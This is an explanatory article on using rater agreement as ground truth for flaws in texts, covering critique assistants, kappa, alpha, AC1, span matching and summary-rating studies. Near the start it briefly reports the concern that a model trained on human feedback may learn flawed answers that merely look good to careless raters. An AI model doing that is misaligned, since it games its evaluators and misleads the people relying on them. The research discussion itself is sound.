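# Inter-annotator agreement as ground truth for flaws in open-ended text

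## Why raters decide what counts as a flaw

A critique is a written comment that names a specific flaw in a text, and it is valid if the text really has that flaw. Teachers, editors and scientific peer reviewers write critiques, and language models now do too. To measure how well a model criticises, researchers need to know which of its critiques are valid. A summary, an essay or a long answer to a question usually has no answer key, so researchers rely on raters, people who judge a text or a critique, and usually count a critique as valid when the raters accept it. That label then serves as ground truth, the answer researchers treat as correct when they score a model or another rater.

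### What a program can check

Companies train language models partly on human feedback. Raters judge the outputs, and training pushes the model towards what they approved. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a study from OpenAI, describes a weakness in this method. If raters do not check carefully, the model may learn to give systematically flawed answers that look good to them. Careful checking takes effort and expertise, and more of both as the tasks get harder. The study proposes a critique assistant, a language model that writes critiques to help a rater judge a text. The proposal assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the text without one, much as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it.

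A critique of a sum is easy to check with code. The sum of 505,579 and 900,050 is 1,405,629. If a model answers 1,505,629 and a critique objects that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, a few lines of code can confirm that the critique is right. The same holds for 3-SAT, a standard computer science puzzle in which the solver has to make each letter true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*", is true. Finding a solution may take a long search, but a critique of a wrong solution only has to name one clause that fails. If the solver made *g* true and both *f* and *a* false, the clause above fails, and looking up the three values shows this.

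Saunders and colleagues wrote programs to check answers for these two tasks, as well as for alphabetizing words and answering multiple-choice reading questions. The programs decide whether an answer is wrong and whether a critique of it is correct, without a rater. They can do this even for questions about prose because the questions come from examinations, so somebody had already decided which option was right.

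Their main task, summarizing one aspect of a passage in at most a paragraph, has no such key. In one example, the aspect is the setting of a story about a quiet king who gives no orders and does the work himself. The story ends with the narrator thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve". The answer describes a medieval kingdom, a good and active king, and a child narrator who wonders why this king is so different. The critique that the answer should mention the video game setting counted as helpful.

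A program can detect that the word "Minecraft" is missing from the summary, but that doesn't settle whether the summary needed it. Every summary leaves things out, and the dispute is over which omissions matter to a reader who asked about the setting. Someone defending the summary could even argue that, within the story, the place is a medieval kingdom.

It is doubtful that a machine applying written criteria could replace raters altogether. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million judgements that people had made in the ordinary course of things on 2.8 million texts, including votes on short stories, editors' picks and decisions to accept scientific papers. They tried to predict these judgements with programs that check measurable properties, with written criteria, and with a model trained directly on the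 texts and judgements. In every field, the written criteria captured more than the programs did, and the trained model captured more than the criteria. In creative writing and peer review, criteria that could be put into words accounted for only about 61 to 85 per cent of the preference, depending on the task. Even in mathematics and software, they did not account for about 8 to 28 per cent. These figures are only indirect evidence about flaws, because what people reward is not quite the same as what is free of flaws.

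### The tasks behind the labels

Saunders and colleagues divided criticism into separate tasks. Raters demonstrated each one, and the models learned from the demonstrations.

| Task | Input | Output | Minecraft example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | A question about a passage | An answer | A summary of the setting |
| Critiqueability | Question and answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain a flaw? | Yes |
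| Critique | Question and answer | A comment that names a flaw | The answer should mention the video game |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer and critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
| Refinement | Question and answer, with or without a critique | A better answer | The kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" |

Raters were told to make one specific point in each critique, so "This answer could be better" did not qualify. They also graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each step meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. In some versions of the task, they sorted critiques of summaries into coverage (missing information), accuracy (wrong information), coherence (confusing or poor writing) and a catch-all category. The Minecraft critique is about coverage.

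Saunders and colleagues counted an answer as flawless if and only if its rater wrote no critique of it. They did not ask raters separately whether the answer contained a flaw. Raters also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and had to write at least one critique if they gave less than a 7, so every answer without a critique had scored a 7. When a rater improved an answer in several steps, the last version counted as flawless and all the earlier ones as flawed.

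This is a sensible way to record flaws, and it is hard to see an alternative at that scale. But the label "no flaw" means only that one person, in one reading, found nothing to write down. If the rater had skimmed the last lines of the king's story, the same summary could have entered the data as flawless.

### Four kinds of judgement

Researchers can ask raters for four different things, and the OpenAI study used all of them. A score covers the whole text, so two raters may both give the Minecraft summary a 5, one because of the missing video game and the other because of the prose. Their scores match even though they object to different flaws. A choice between two texts, or a ranking of several, shows which ones a rater thinks are better, but not which ones have serious flaws.

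Raters may also mark a span, the stretch of text where they think the flaw lies. Saunders and colleagues had raters highlight words in the answer for accuracy and coherence critiques. For coverage critiques, raters highlighted words in the passage instead, because something missing from a summary has no location in it. In the king's story, they would presumably highlight "Minecraft Steve".

The remaining kind is a verdict on a critique written by another person or a model. Raters in the study saw between 8 and 16 model-written critiques of an answer and accepted or rejected each. Those who rejected them all then had to judge whether any helpful critique existed. A verdict comes closest to measuring validity, but the word "helpful" mixed validity with importance, since a true comment can be too trivial to help. Saunders and colleagues noticed the problem and sometimes asked raters to mark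 which critiques were clearly helpful and which were nit-picky.

Verdicts are also easier to compare than written criticisms. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels and interviewed ten researchers. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, they point out that agreement is not necessarily meaningful when people produce new text or express a preference. Two raters who criticise the same summary will hardly ever write the same sentence, but a verdict reduces each criticism to a yes or a no.

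### Agreement as evidence and agreement as definition

Suppose five raters, working separately, all accept the Minecraft critique. We can treat their agreement as evidence of a flaw that existed before anyone looked, or as what defines the flaw. On the second view, the omission is a flaw because suitable raters accept the critique, and there is no further fact for them to get right or wrong.

Philosophers know this contrast from Plato's *Euthyphro*, where the two speakers agree that the gods love all and only pious acts. They disagree about whether the gods love the acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Crispin Wright put the matter in a general form, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives as follows:

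*x* is *F* if and only if *S* judges that *x* is *F*, under certain conditions.

Here *x* is a thing, *F* a quality and *S* a judge. Both parties can accept the formula and still disagree about which half explains the other. A square surface is square whatever anyone thinks, and even an observer in ideal conditions could be mistaken about it. Colour is the standard example of a quality that depends on judgement. If an attentive observer with normal eyesight judges in good daylight that a thing is red, then it is red. The question for critiques is whether flaws are more like shapes or colours.

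It is natural for people who build critique assistants to treat agreement between raters as evidence that a flaw is real. Saunders and colleagues wanted to help raters find flaws they would have missed, which assumes that flaws exist whether or not raters notice them. Agreement is also easy to calculate. It requires only several judgements of each item, whereas checking those judgements against true answers would require having the answers already, and then nobody would need raters. Harvey and colleagues report that many teams therefore use agreement as a stand-in for the truth and keep whatever label most raters chose. They object that agreement is evidence of reliability, which is how far a judgement gives the same result when repeated, but does not establish validity, which is whether the judgement measures what it should.

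Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the same idea as an equation:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

$Y_{ijt}$ is the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t*, and $\mu_j$ is the item's true label. The other terms are sources of error: $\beta_j$ comes from the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ from the rater's lasting habits or lack of expertise, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ from passing causes such as fatigue. Adding raters reduces the error from $\rho_i$ and $\sigma_{ijt}$, provided that the raters' habits and lapses do not all push the labels in the same direction. It does not reduce the error from $\beta_j$, which affects everyone who judges the item. For example, raters who had never heard of Minecraft might all take "Minecraft Steve" for a nickname and pass the summary. This would be a shared error, a mistake that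 many raters make on the same item for the same reason, and their agreement would be as high as if they were all right.

The clearest case of defining a quality by agreement comes from psychology. In 1982 Teresa Amabile published the consensual assessment technique, a method for measuring creativity in experiments. In *Consensual Assessment*, Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) define a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". In a typical experiment, people spend about fifteen minutes making a collage from coloured paper, and about ten judges, often artists, rate the results. The judges receive no training or criteria and may not confer. If their ratings are consistent enough, the researchers average them. They don't test the ratings any further for correctness, because the method defines validity as agreement between judges.

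The consensual assessment technique is attractive because nobody has to define creativity to use it. Amabile and Pillemer (2012) argue in *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* that it avoids the difficulty of finding ultimate "objective" criteria and resembles the way people judge creative work outside the laboratory. Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, see its neutrality about criteria as a way out of a long dispute over definitions. Jeffries (2012) observes in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that the judges need not even know why they agree. Much of this also applies to prose. Readers who find a paragraph confusing may be unable to name the rule it breaks, but if every competent reader is confused, it would be odd to insist that the paragraph might really be clear.

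The definition limits who can judge. Amabile's observers must be familiar with the kind of work they judge, a condition that many people meet for collages but few meet for physics. Wright's "certain conditions" also restrict whose judgment counts, so someone who takes agreement as the definition can dismiss the verdict of a rater who skimmed the story. But somebody then has to decide who is a suitable judge. The philosopher David Hume faced this problem in the eighteenth century, when he defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of "true critics", people of good sense and long practice who are free of prejudice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, some commentators have found the proposal circular because it identifies the best works as those that true critics endorse, and true critics as those who endorse the best works. Anyone who defines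 flaws by agreement therefore needs a way to describe a suitable rater that doesn't depend on knowing which texts are flawed.

Amabile also does not fully trust agreement in her own procedure. Each judge sees the collages in a different random order, because a shared order might itself produce agreement. In new applications, judges also rate technical skill and, where relevant, visual appeal, so that researchers can check whether judges who call a product creative just mean that they like it. These precautions guard against spurious agreement, but it is hard to explain how agreement could be spurious if creativity is nothing more than agreement. Alongside the consensual definition, Amabile kept a conceptual one that defines a creative product as a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task.

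Both ways of interpreting agreement assume that one verdict should hold for everybody. Chew and colleagues extend their model to tasks where the true label may differ from rater to rater, as it might for hate speech. Hume also thought some differences between good critics were blameless. If flaws in essays or summaries sometimes depend on the rater in this way, someone may be able to fairly criticise any text, and Saunders and colleagues concede this for tasks on which raters' preferences differ.

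A single account probably doesn't fit every critique. A claim that a summary contradicts its source looks like a claim about shape, while a complaint that the prose is confusing looks more like one about colour. Many critiques contain both elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts the factual statement that *Hamlet* is a play by Shakespeare with the value judgement that *Hamlet* is a flawed play. The Minecraft critique contains both a factual claim and a value judgement. Raters who deny that the story mentions Minecraft have misread it. Whether a summary of the setting should mention it depends on what readers want from a summary, and the agreement of suitable readers may be the only standard for deciding that.

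## How agreement is calculated

Suppose two raters, working separately, accept or reject the same 100 critiques. They both accept 80 and both reject 5. The first rater accepts 8 that the second rejects, and the second accepts 7 that the first rejects. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement, so here it is 85 per cent.

Percentage agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because raters would agree on some items even if they never read them. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains that this chance agreement depends on the number of possible answers and how common each one is. Two raters who guess at random agree half the time if there are two answers, but only a third of the time if there are three. If both raters accept 95 per cent of critiques at random, they will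 agree on 90.5 per cent of them, so a reported agreement of 90 per cent would be slightly worse than guessing.

### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected coefficients compare the agreement that raters reached with the agreement they could have reached beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

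Cohen's kappa (1960) estimates $P_e$ from how often each rater gives each answer. In the example, the first rater accepts 88 critiques and the second accepts 87. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept a given critique with probability 0.88 × 0.87, or about 0.766, and both would reject it with probability 0.12 × 0.13, or about 0.016. Adding these gives a chance agreement of 0.78 and a kappa of about 0.31.

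Suppose the raters judge another 100 critiques. They both accept 43, both reject 42, and disagree on 15, split 8 and 7 as before.

| | Lopsided batch | Balanced batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 80 | 43 |
| Both reject | 5 | 42 |
| Only the first rater accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second rater accepts | 7 | 7 |
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

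Cohen's kappa suits two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories. For more raters, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which has the same formula but counts agreeing pairs of raters. If four of five raters accept a critique, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so observed agreement on that critique is 0.6. Fleiss' kappa also estimates chance agreement from all raters' pooled answers. Artstein and Poesio point out that it is misnamed, since it extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which pools answers in the same way. Pooling usually makes little difference, and in the lopsided batch it also gives 0.31.

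Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between judgements of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two judgements in the data, regardless of item. With yes-or-no verdicts, every disagreement counts as 1, and alpha almost equals Fleiss' kappa. For the lopsided batch, alpha is 0.32.

Alpha is more useful when some disagreements are worse than others, because researchers can choose how to measure the distance between two answers. If they use the squared difference for scores from 1 to 7, a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 2 against a 7 counts as 25, whereas ordinary kappa would treat the two cases alike. Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, used it for a set of preferences between model outputs because the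 number of raters varied from item to item, and Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every item.

The intraclass correlation is meant for numerical scores. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, explain it through the general definition of reliability as a ratio:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

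The result is close to 1 when scores differ mainly because the texts differ, and close to 0 when they differ mainly because the raters differ.

Koo and Li list ten forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient, and the choice of form can change the result substantially. Suppose one rater gives four summaries 3, 4, 5 and 6, and another gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7. A form that measures consistency ignores the constant difference and gives 1, while one that measures absolute agreement gives 0.77. The forms also differ in whether they estimate the reliability of a single rater's scores or of scores averaged across raters. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.40, the average of ten such raters has a reliability of about 0.87, so high reliability for averaged scores is weak evidence that any two raters agree closely.

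### Rare flaws

The lopsided batch has a lower kappa only because rejections are rare in it. The same would happen if two raters checked 100 summaries for flaws and passed most of them. Artstein and Poesio show why with a little algebra. Let $\delta$ be the share of items that both raters put in the rare category, and $\varepsilon$ half the share on which they disagree. If the raters use the rare category equally often, then

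$$\kappa = \frac{\delta}{\delta + \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - (\delta + \varepsilon)}$$

In the lopsided batch, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.075, so kappa is 0.40 minus 0.09, or 0.31. The 0.40 means that when one rater rejects a critique, the other also rejects it about 40 per cent of the time. The 80 critiques that both accept hardly affect the result.

Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified because reliable raters should be able to tell the categories apart. When one category is very common, raters who cannot tell them apart will still agree most of the time by choosing it.

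Many statisticians and medical researchers regard the low value as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. The calculations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* show the effect clearly once one category covers more than about 60 per cent of items. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that kappa uses all the ratings to estimate chance agreement, although the estimate is supposed to show what chance alone would produce. For the lopsided batch, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is 78 per cent, which is hard to believe of two raters who read every critique carefully.

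Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the general formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, $P_e$ is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pooled share of acceptances, so $P_e$ cannot exceed one half. AC1 is 0.81 for the lopsided batch and 0.70 for the balanced one. The balanced batch therefore looks less reliable than the lopsided one under AC1, although it looks much more reliable under kappa.

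The choice of coefficient can change how much annotators appear to agree. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had professional copy-editors mark faults in news articles and in answers to questions. For the factual-error label, kappa was 0.18 and AC1 was 0.75. The editors also judged whether each text was "slop" overall, and pairwise kappas for this judgement ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Shaib and colleagues attribute these low values to the rarity of the label, but rarity cannot be the main explanation, because the editors gave the label to 36 per cent of articles on average and AC1 was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21.

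Whether kappa or AC1 is more informative depends on what the labels are for. If researchers want to remove bad critiques from a data set, the lopsided batch should worry them despite its AC1 of 0.81, because both raters rejected only 5 of the 20 critiques that at least one of them rejected. If researchers only want to know how many labels would change with a different rater, the plain 85 per cent is more useful than either coefficient. Artstein and Poesio advise researchers to publish the full table of counts, which solves most of the problem because readers can then calculate whatever they need.

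### Agreement on spans

Comparing spans is harder because raters choose where each one begins and ends. Suppose a summary of the king's story contains the sentence "The story is set in a medieval kingdom ruled by a quiet king." One rater marks "medieval kingdom" as a flaw, and another marks "set in a medieval kingdom". They seem to have the same objection, but their measured agreement can range from zero to perfect, depending on how partial overlap is counted.

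| Matching rule | What the rule compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Both boundaries; the spans start at different words | 0 |
| One shared boundary | Either boundary; both spans end at "kingdom" | 1 |
| Any overlap | Whether the spans share a word | 1 |
| F1 on words | Precision 2/2, recall 2/5 | 0.57 |
| Shared words as a part of all marked words | 2 out of 5 | 0.40 |

Researchers can measure agreement between two raters with precision and recall, which come from the testing of search programs. They treat one rater's markings as the answer key. Precision is the share of the other rater's markings that match the key, and recall is the share of the key that the other rater found. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. *RLIMS-P*, a study of a tool for mining biology papers, explains that F1 is the same whichever rater supplies the key, because swapping the raters only swaps precision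 and recall.

F1 also has the advantage of ignoring text that nobody marked. Researchers could calculate kappa word by word instead, but it would depend on the length of the text. For the 13-word sentence above, kappa is 0.45. If that sentence is part of a 130-word summary with no other markings, kappa rises to 0.56. As the summary gets longer, kappa approaches the F1 of 0.57.

Lee and Sun (2019), in *A Study on Agreement in PICO Span Annotations*, measured how much the matching rule affects agreement scores. Raters had marked the phrases in medical abstracts that describe the patients, the treatments and the outcomes. For outcomes, the average F1 between medical experts was 0.36 with exact matching, 0.65 when one shared boundary was enough, and 0.71 when any overlap counted. In one sentence, 12 raters marked the same description of patients in three different ways, all of them reasonable.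 Lee and Sun conclude that exact matching alone understates agreement, and recommend using both exact and looser matching.

Blurred boundaries seem to explain the experts' disagreement. They explain only part of the disagreement among crowd workers, raters hired through an online marketplace, whose F1 on outcomes in the same abstracts was only 0.26 even when any overlap counted as a match. The overlap rule can also be too lenient, because a rater who highlighted a whole abstract would match every span in it. The crowd workers marked longer phrases than the experts, and under this rule they found 79 per cent of the experts' outcome spans, although only 36 per cent of their own spans matched an expert's.

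Overlap also doesn't show whether raters object to the same thing. Shaib and colleagues report that 64 to 80 per cent of their editors' spans overlapped, depending on the pair of editors, but spans can count as overlapping even when one editor finds a sentence false and the other finds it wordy.

To calculate alpha for spans, someone still has to choose a rule for the distance between two spans. Artstein and Poesio asked raters to mark the part of a dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to, then calculated alpha on the same markings in several ways. Alpha was 0.998 for the beginnings of the spans when they compared positions within the whole dialogue. It fell to 0.167 for the beginnings and 0.122 for the ends when they measured positions from the referring word. Comparing the sets of marked words gave values between 0.45 and 0.55.

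Krippendorff designed a version of alpha for spans, which squares the length of any stretch that only one rater marked. Oddly, this can produce more disagreement when two raters' spans overlap than when one rater marks nothing. In the sentence about the kingdom, the second rater marked the same two words as the first plus three more, so the disagreement is three squared, or 9. If the second rater had marked nothing, it would have been two squared, or 4.

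The gamma measure, which Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, is designed to compare all the spans in a text together. It pairs the raters' spans to minimize the total mismatch in position and label, including a penalty for each unpaired span. It then divides that total by the mismatch that randomly placed spans would produce, and subtracts the result from 1. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand which spans count as the same, but they do have to decide how heavily to penalize a shifted boundary, a different label and a missing span.

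### Missed flaws

When raters write critiques freely, they have no list of items to agree or disagree on. If one rater writes that a summary should include a video game and another doesn't mention this, the second rater may have rejected the point or overlooked it, and the data look the same in both cases.

Calculating kappa requires a count of the flaws that both raters considered and rejected, which nobody can supply. *Social tagging in the life sciences*, which compares the keywords that readers attach to scientific papers, handles the same problem with positive specific agreement. This is twice the number of shared keywords divided by the total number that the two readers chose, and it is the same as F1. If two raters write five critiques each and two of them make the same point, positive specific agreement is 4/10, or 0.40. Someone first has to decide which critiques make the same point.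 That may be a matter of opinion if one rater wants the summary to mention the video game and another complains that it misses the joke.

The formula also counts every unmatched critique as a disagreement, although many may be oversights. Artstein and Poesio saw the effect of oversights when 18 raters linked the expressions in a dialogue to the things they referred to. The raters mostly agreed about what each expression meant, but almost none marked every mention of a thing. When the calculation compared complete sets of mentions, Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.63 to 0.48, while alpha, which counted partly matching sets as partial agreement, rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

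Treating a rater's silence as disagreement understates agreement. The obvious remedy is to show each rater the critiques that only the other one wrote and ask whether they accept them. The example has six such critiques. If the raters accept five of them, they agree on seven of the eight distinct points, and most of the apparent disagreement was oversight. But reading a critique may also persuade a rater, so this procedure could overstate agreement.

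### Cut-offs for good agreement

Researchers often translate a coefficient into a word. On a widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 is "fair", between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate", between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", and above 0.8 "almost perfect". Agreement is thus fair in the lopsided batch and substantial in the balanced one. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of child care, reports that Landis and Koch themselves described these guidelines as completely arbitrary.

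In computational linguistics, a stricter convention treats values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace it to a 1980 book by Krippendorff, and a 1996 paper by Jean Carletta made it popular in the field. Krippendorff called the 0.67 limit "highly tentative and cautious", and later treated 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose. Koo and Li say the intraclass correlation has no standard values, but suggest 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as the lower limits of moderate, good and excellent reliability.

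These thresholds rest mostly on experience. Artstein and Poesio say that in their own projects only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, but that other researchers have built useful collections at 0.7, and they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose. They also describe simulations in which agreement poorly predicted how well a program could learn from the labels. Programs learned well from unreliable labels if the raters' disagreements were random, and badly from reliable ones if the disagreements followed a pattern.

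A cut-off for one coefficient does not apply to another. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first is moderate agreement and the second is substantial, though both were calculated from the same diagnoses. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says the scale is inappropriate for AC1.

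Using any of these limits as a pass mark is hard to defend. In a later chapter, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore the data, because an overall coefficient can hide difficult items, confusing labels and differences between raters. For critiques, knowing that raters agree about factual errors and disagree about style would be more useful than knowing that their overall kappa is 0.67.

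### Reliability and validity

All these coefficients measure reliability, not validity. The word "true" in the formula for the intraclass correlation can obscure this. Researchers calculate the coefficient from the scores alone, so the "true" variance is whatever variance the raters' scores share. If every rater gives longer summaries higher scores, that preference counts as true variance and raises the coefficient.

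The lopsided batch shows how little agreement reveals about correctness. If each critique is either valid or not, one rater is wrong whenever the two split, so the 15 splits contain 15 wrong verdicts out of 200. The raters' average accuracy is therefore at most 92.5 per cent, and it would be 7.5 per cent if they were both wrong about all 85 critiques on which they agreed. Kappa, alpha and AC1 cannot narrow this range, because they use the same four counts.

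Low reliability is a sign that labels may not be valid. Artstein and Poesio argue that if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labels do not suit the material. High reliability is much weaker evidence that labels are valid, because raters can make the same mistakes consistently, and Elangovan and colleagues note that the measures were not designed to detect this.

Which raters agree can matter as much as how often they agree. Artstein and Poesio compare two stock analysts, an optimist who usually says "buy" and a pessimist who usually says "sell". They agree less often than two like-minded analysts would, but their advice deserves more confidence when they do agree. By the same reasoning, a critique is more likely to be invalid if a lenient and a strict rater both reject it than if two strict raters do. Artstein and Poesio therefore recommend alpha or Fleiss' kappa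 for measuring reliability, but think Cohen's kappa, which takes each rater's leanings into account, is a better guide to how far to trust the labels on which raters agree.

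## How far raters agree about flaws in summaries

Two people choosing between two summaries of the same text pick the same one about three times in four. When they mark the words that contain an error, they often mark different words. These results cannot be compared on one scale, but figures from a single study can show which judgements people share.

### Choosing the better summary

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters to pick the best of four machine-written summaries of a Reddit post. The raters, hired through the labelling company Scale AI, were given instructions and about 100 examples. They picked the same summary as a researcher 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers agreed with each other only about 60 per cent of the time, though that figure also covers a second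 task, choosing the most positive continuation of a story.

Some raters apparently took a shortcut by checking whether a summary copied its sentences from the post, since a copied sentence is unlikely to be false. Two raters who do this can agree without thinking much about what the summary leaves out.

A year later, an overlapping team tried to bring raters closer to the researchers' standard (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*). Raters chose between two summaries instead of four. New raters practised on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers preferred and why. The team kept only raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It also answered raters' questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading a post, raters wrote down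 what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have overlooked after reading it.

| Comparison | Researchers with each other | Hired raters with researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Two summaries from the same small model | 73% | 77% |
| Hardest pairs: two summaries from one model trained on raters' choices | about 65% | about 65% (weakest raters) |
| Easiest pairs: a model's summary against the post author's own | about 80% | about 85% (best raters) |
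| Cases that the researchers had discussed | about 95% | – |

Hired raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time (standard error 2 points), about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent, standard error 4 points). This is partly because raters who often disagreed with the researchers lost the work. The figures also leave out comparisons where either person had no preference, which probably makes agreement look higher.

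Agreement among the researchers barely changed once guessing is taken into account. As a share of the agreement possible beyond guessing, it was 0.47 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. The raw figure rose from 60 to 73 per cent, but the 73 per cent came from choices between two options, where guessing alone gives 50 per cent. Hired raters' agreement with researchers, measured as the same share, rose from 0.28 to 0.54. The tasks were not identical, but training and selection seem to have brought hired raters closer to the researchers' standard without making the researchers agree more with one another.

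The 95 per cent agreement after discussion suggests that the researchers could resolve most of their disagreements. One researcher may have pointed out things that another had missed, or one may just have given way.

In the data that Stiennon and colleagues used for training, hired raters agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If every comparison has a right answer and everyone, researchers included, errs independently and equally often, then 72 per cent agreement means that each person is right about 83 per cent of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92 per cent of the time and would match a researcher about 78 per cent of the time, close to the observed 77. But the same figures would appear if there were no right answers and, for every pair of summaries, 83 per cent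 of people preferred the same one, so one cannot tell from agreement rates alone whether raters make mistakes or differ in taste.

### The wedding dress

One comparison that Stiennon and colleagues published shows how raters can disagree about which summary is better without disagreeing about the flaws. In the post being summarised, a woman on a wedding-planning forum says she is going to look at dresses on Friday with her future mother-in-law. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries that trying on dresses will make her cry and that this will offend her future mother-in-law. She also complains about her likely bridesmaids: her best friend lives in another state, her sister feels entitled to be maid of honour, and getting everyone together is almost impossible.

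According to summary A, the woman has doubts about whether to try on wedding dresses and about her bridal party's ability to get things done. According to summary B, she thinks she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers consider A inaccurate because she never explicitly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They consider B entirely accurate but think it misses the essence of the post.

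All seven raters could have accepted both criticisms and still split over which flaw was worse. The instructions ranked capturing the essence of the post above accuracy, but stated that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one against the other. Only 9 of the 21 possible pairs of raters agree (43 per cent), which is less than guessing would give. However, this figure doesn't measure whether they would agree on a critique such as "A misstates her worry".

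They might not agree on that either. The woman writes that she doesn't know whether she will cry, but in B she thinks she will, so a strict reader could also call B inaccurate. A lenient reader could find A a fair paraphrase of someone who dreads the fitting.

Stiennon and colleagues picked the example by hand from ten closely divided comparisons to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how often raters face that conflict.

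### Judging critiques

Saunders and colleagues found that raters agreed no more readily about critiques than about whole summaries, although a critique makes only one point and so might be easier to agree about. Agreement was about 75 per cent both when raters compared critiques by helpfulness and when they compared answers.

The case for critique assistants assumes that critiques are easier to judge. If they are, we would expect raters to agree more often, but here they didn't.

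The result does not refute the assumption. Raters who compare two valid critiques have to decide which flaw matters more, the same kind of weighing that divided the raters in the wedding example. Judging whether a single critique is valid could be more reliable. Raters could also judge critiques more accurately than whole answers without agreeing more often, if they tend to make the same mistakes about whole answers. The summaries were also not very hard to judge, as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, so critiques had limited room to make the job easier.

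Another part of the study offers some indirect evidence about simple verdicts. Raters who had written deliberately misleading summaries later judged other raters' critiques of those summaries. They considered 73 per cent valid when the critics had worked alone and 71 per cent when the critics had seen suggestions from a model. So raters rejected more than a quarter of the critiques that others had thought worth making. But writing the summaries might have made these judges better informed or more defensive.

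### Marking errors in the text

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNAC*, studied coherence in machine-written summaries of books and films. The summaries were about 35 to 40 sentences long. Three crowd workers scored the coherence of 100 summaries from 1 to 5. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.19, compared with 0.48 for crowd workers who scored much shorter news summaries in SummEval, an earlier collection.

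They then broke up the task so that raters read two to four sentences at a time, marked each error and gave its type. Three of the researchers annotated ten summaries as experts, and 11 crowd workers who had passed a qualification task annotated 150, with three workers for each summary. Alpha for whether a passage contained any coherence error was 0.90 among the experts and 0.69 among the crowd workers. For single sentences, it was 0.77 and 0.59.

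The overall scores may have been so unreliable partly because raters were not really scoring coherence. The scores correlated at −0.34 with the number of language errors, such as bad grammar and repetition, and at only −0.26 with the number of coherence errors.

Two raters can find the same passage incoherent for different reasons, so Goyal and colleagues also calculated alpha word by word for each type of error.

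| Coherence error | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| A new character appears without an introduction | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| The scene changes abruptly | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| The text refers to an event or object as if the reader already knew about it | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| The summary contradicts itself | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Disagreement about where a flawed span starts and ends explains only part of the low agreement. When Goyal and colleagues treated overlapping spans as identical, alpha rose, but only to 0.39 among experts and 0.22 among crowd workers for missing references, and to 0.29 and 0.21 for contradictions.

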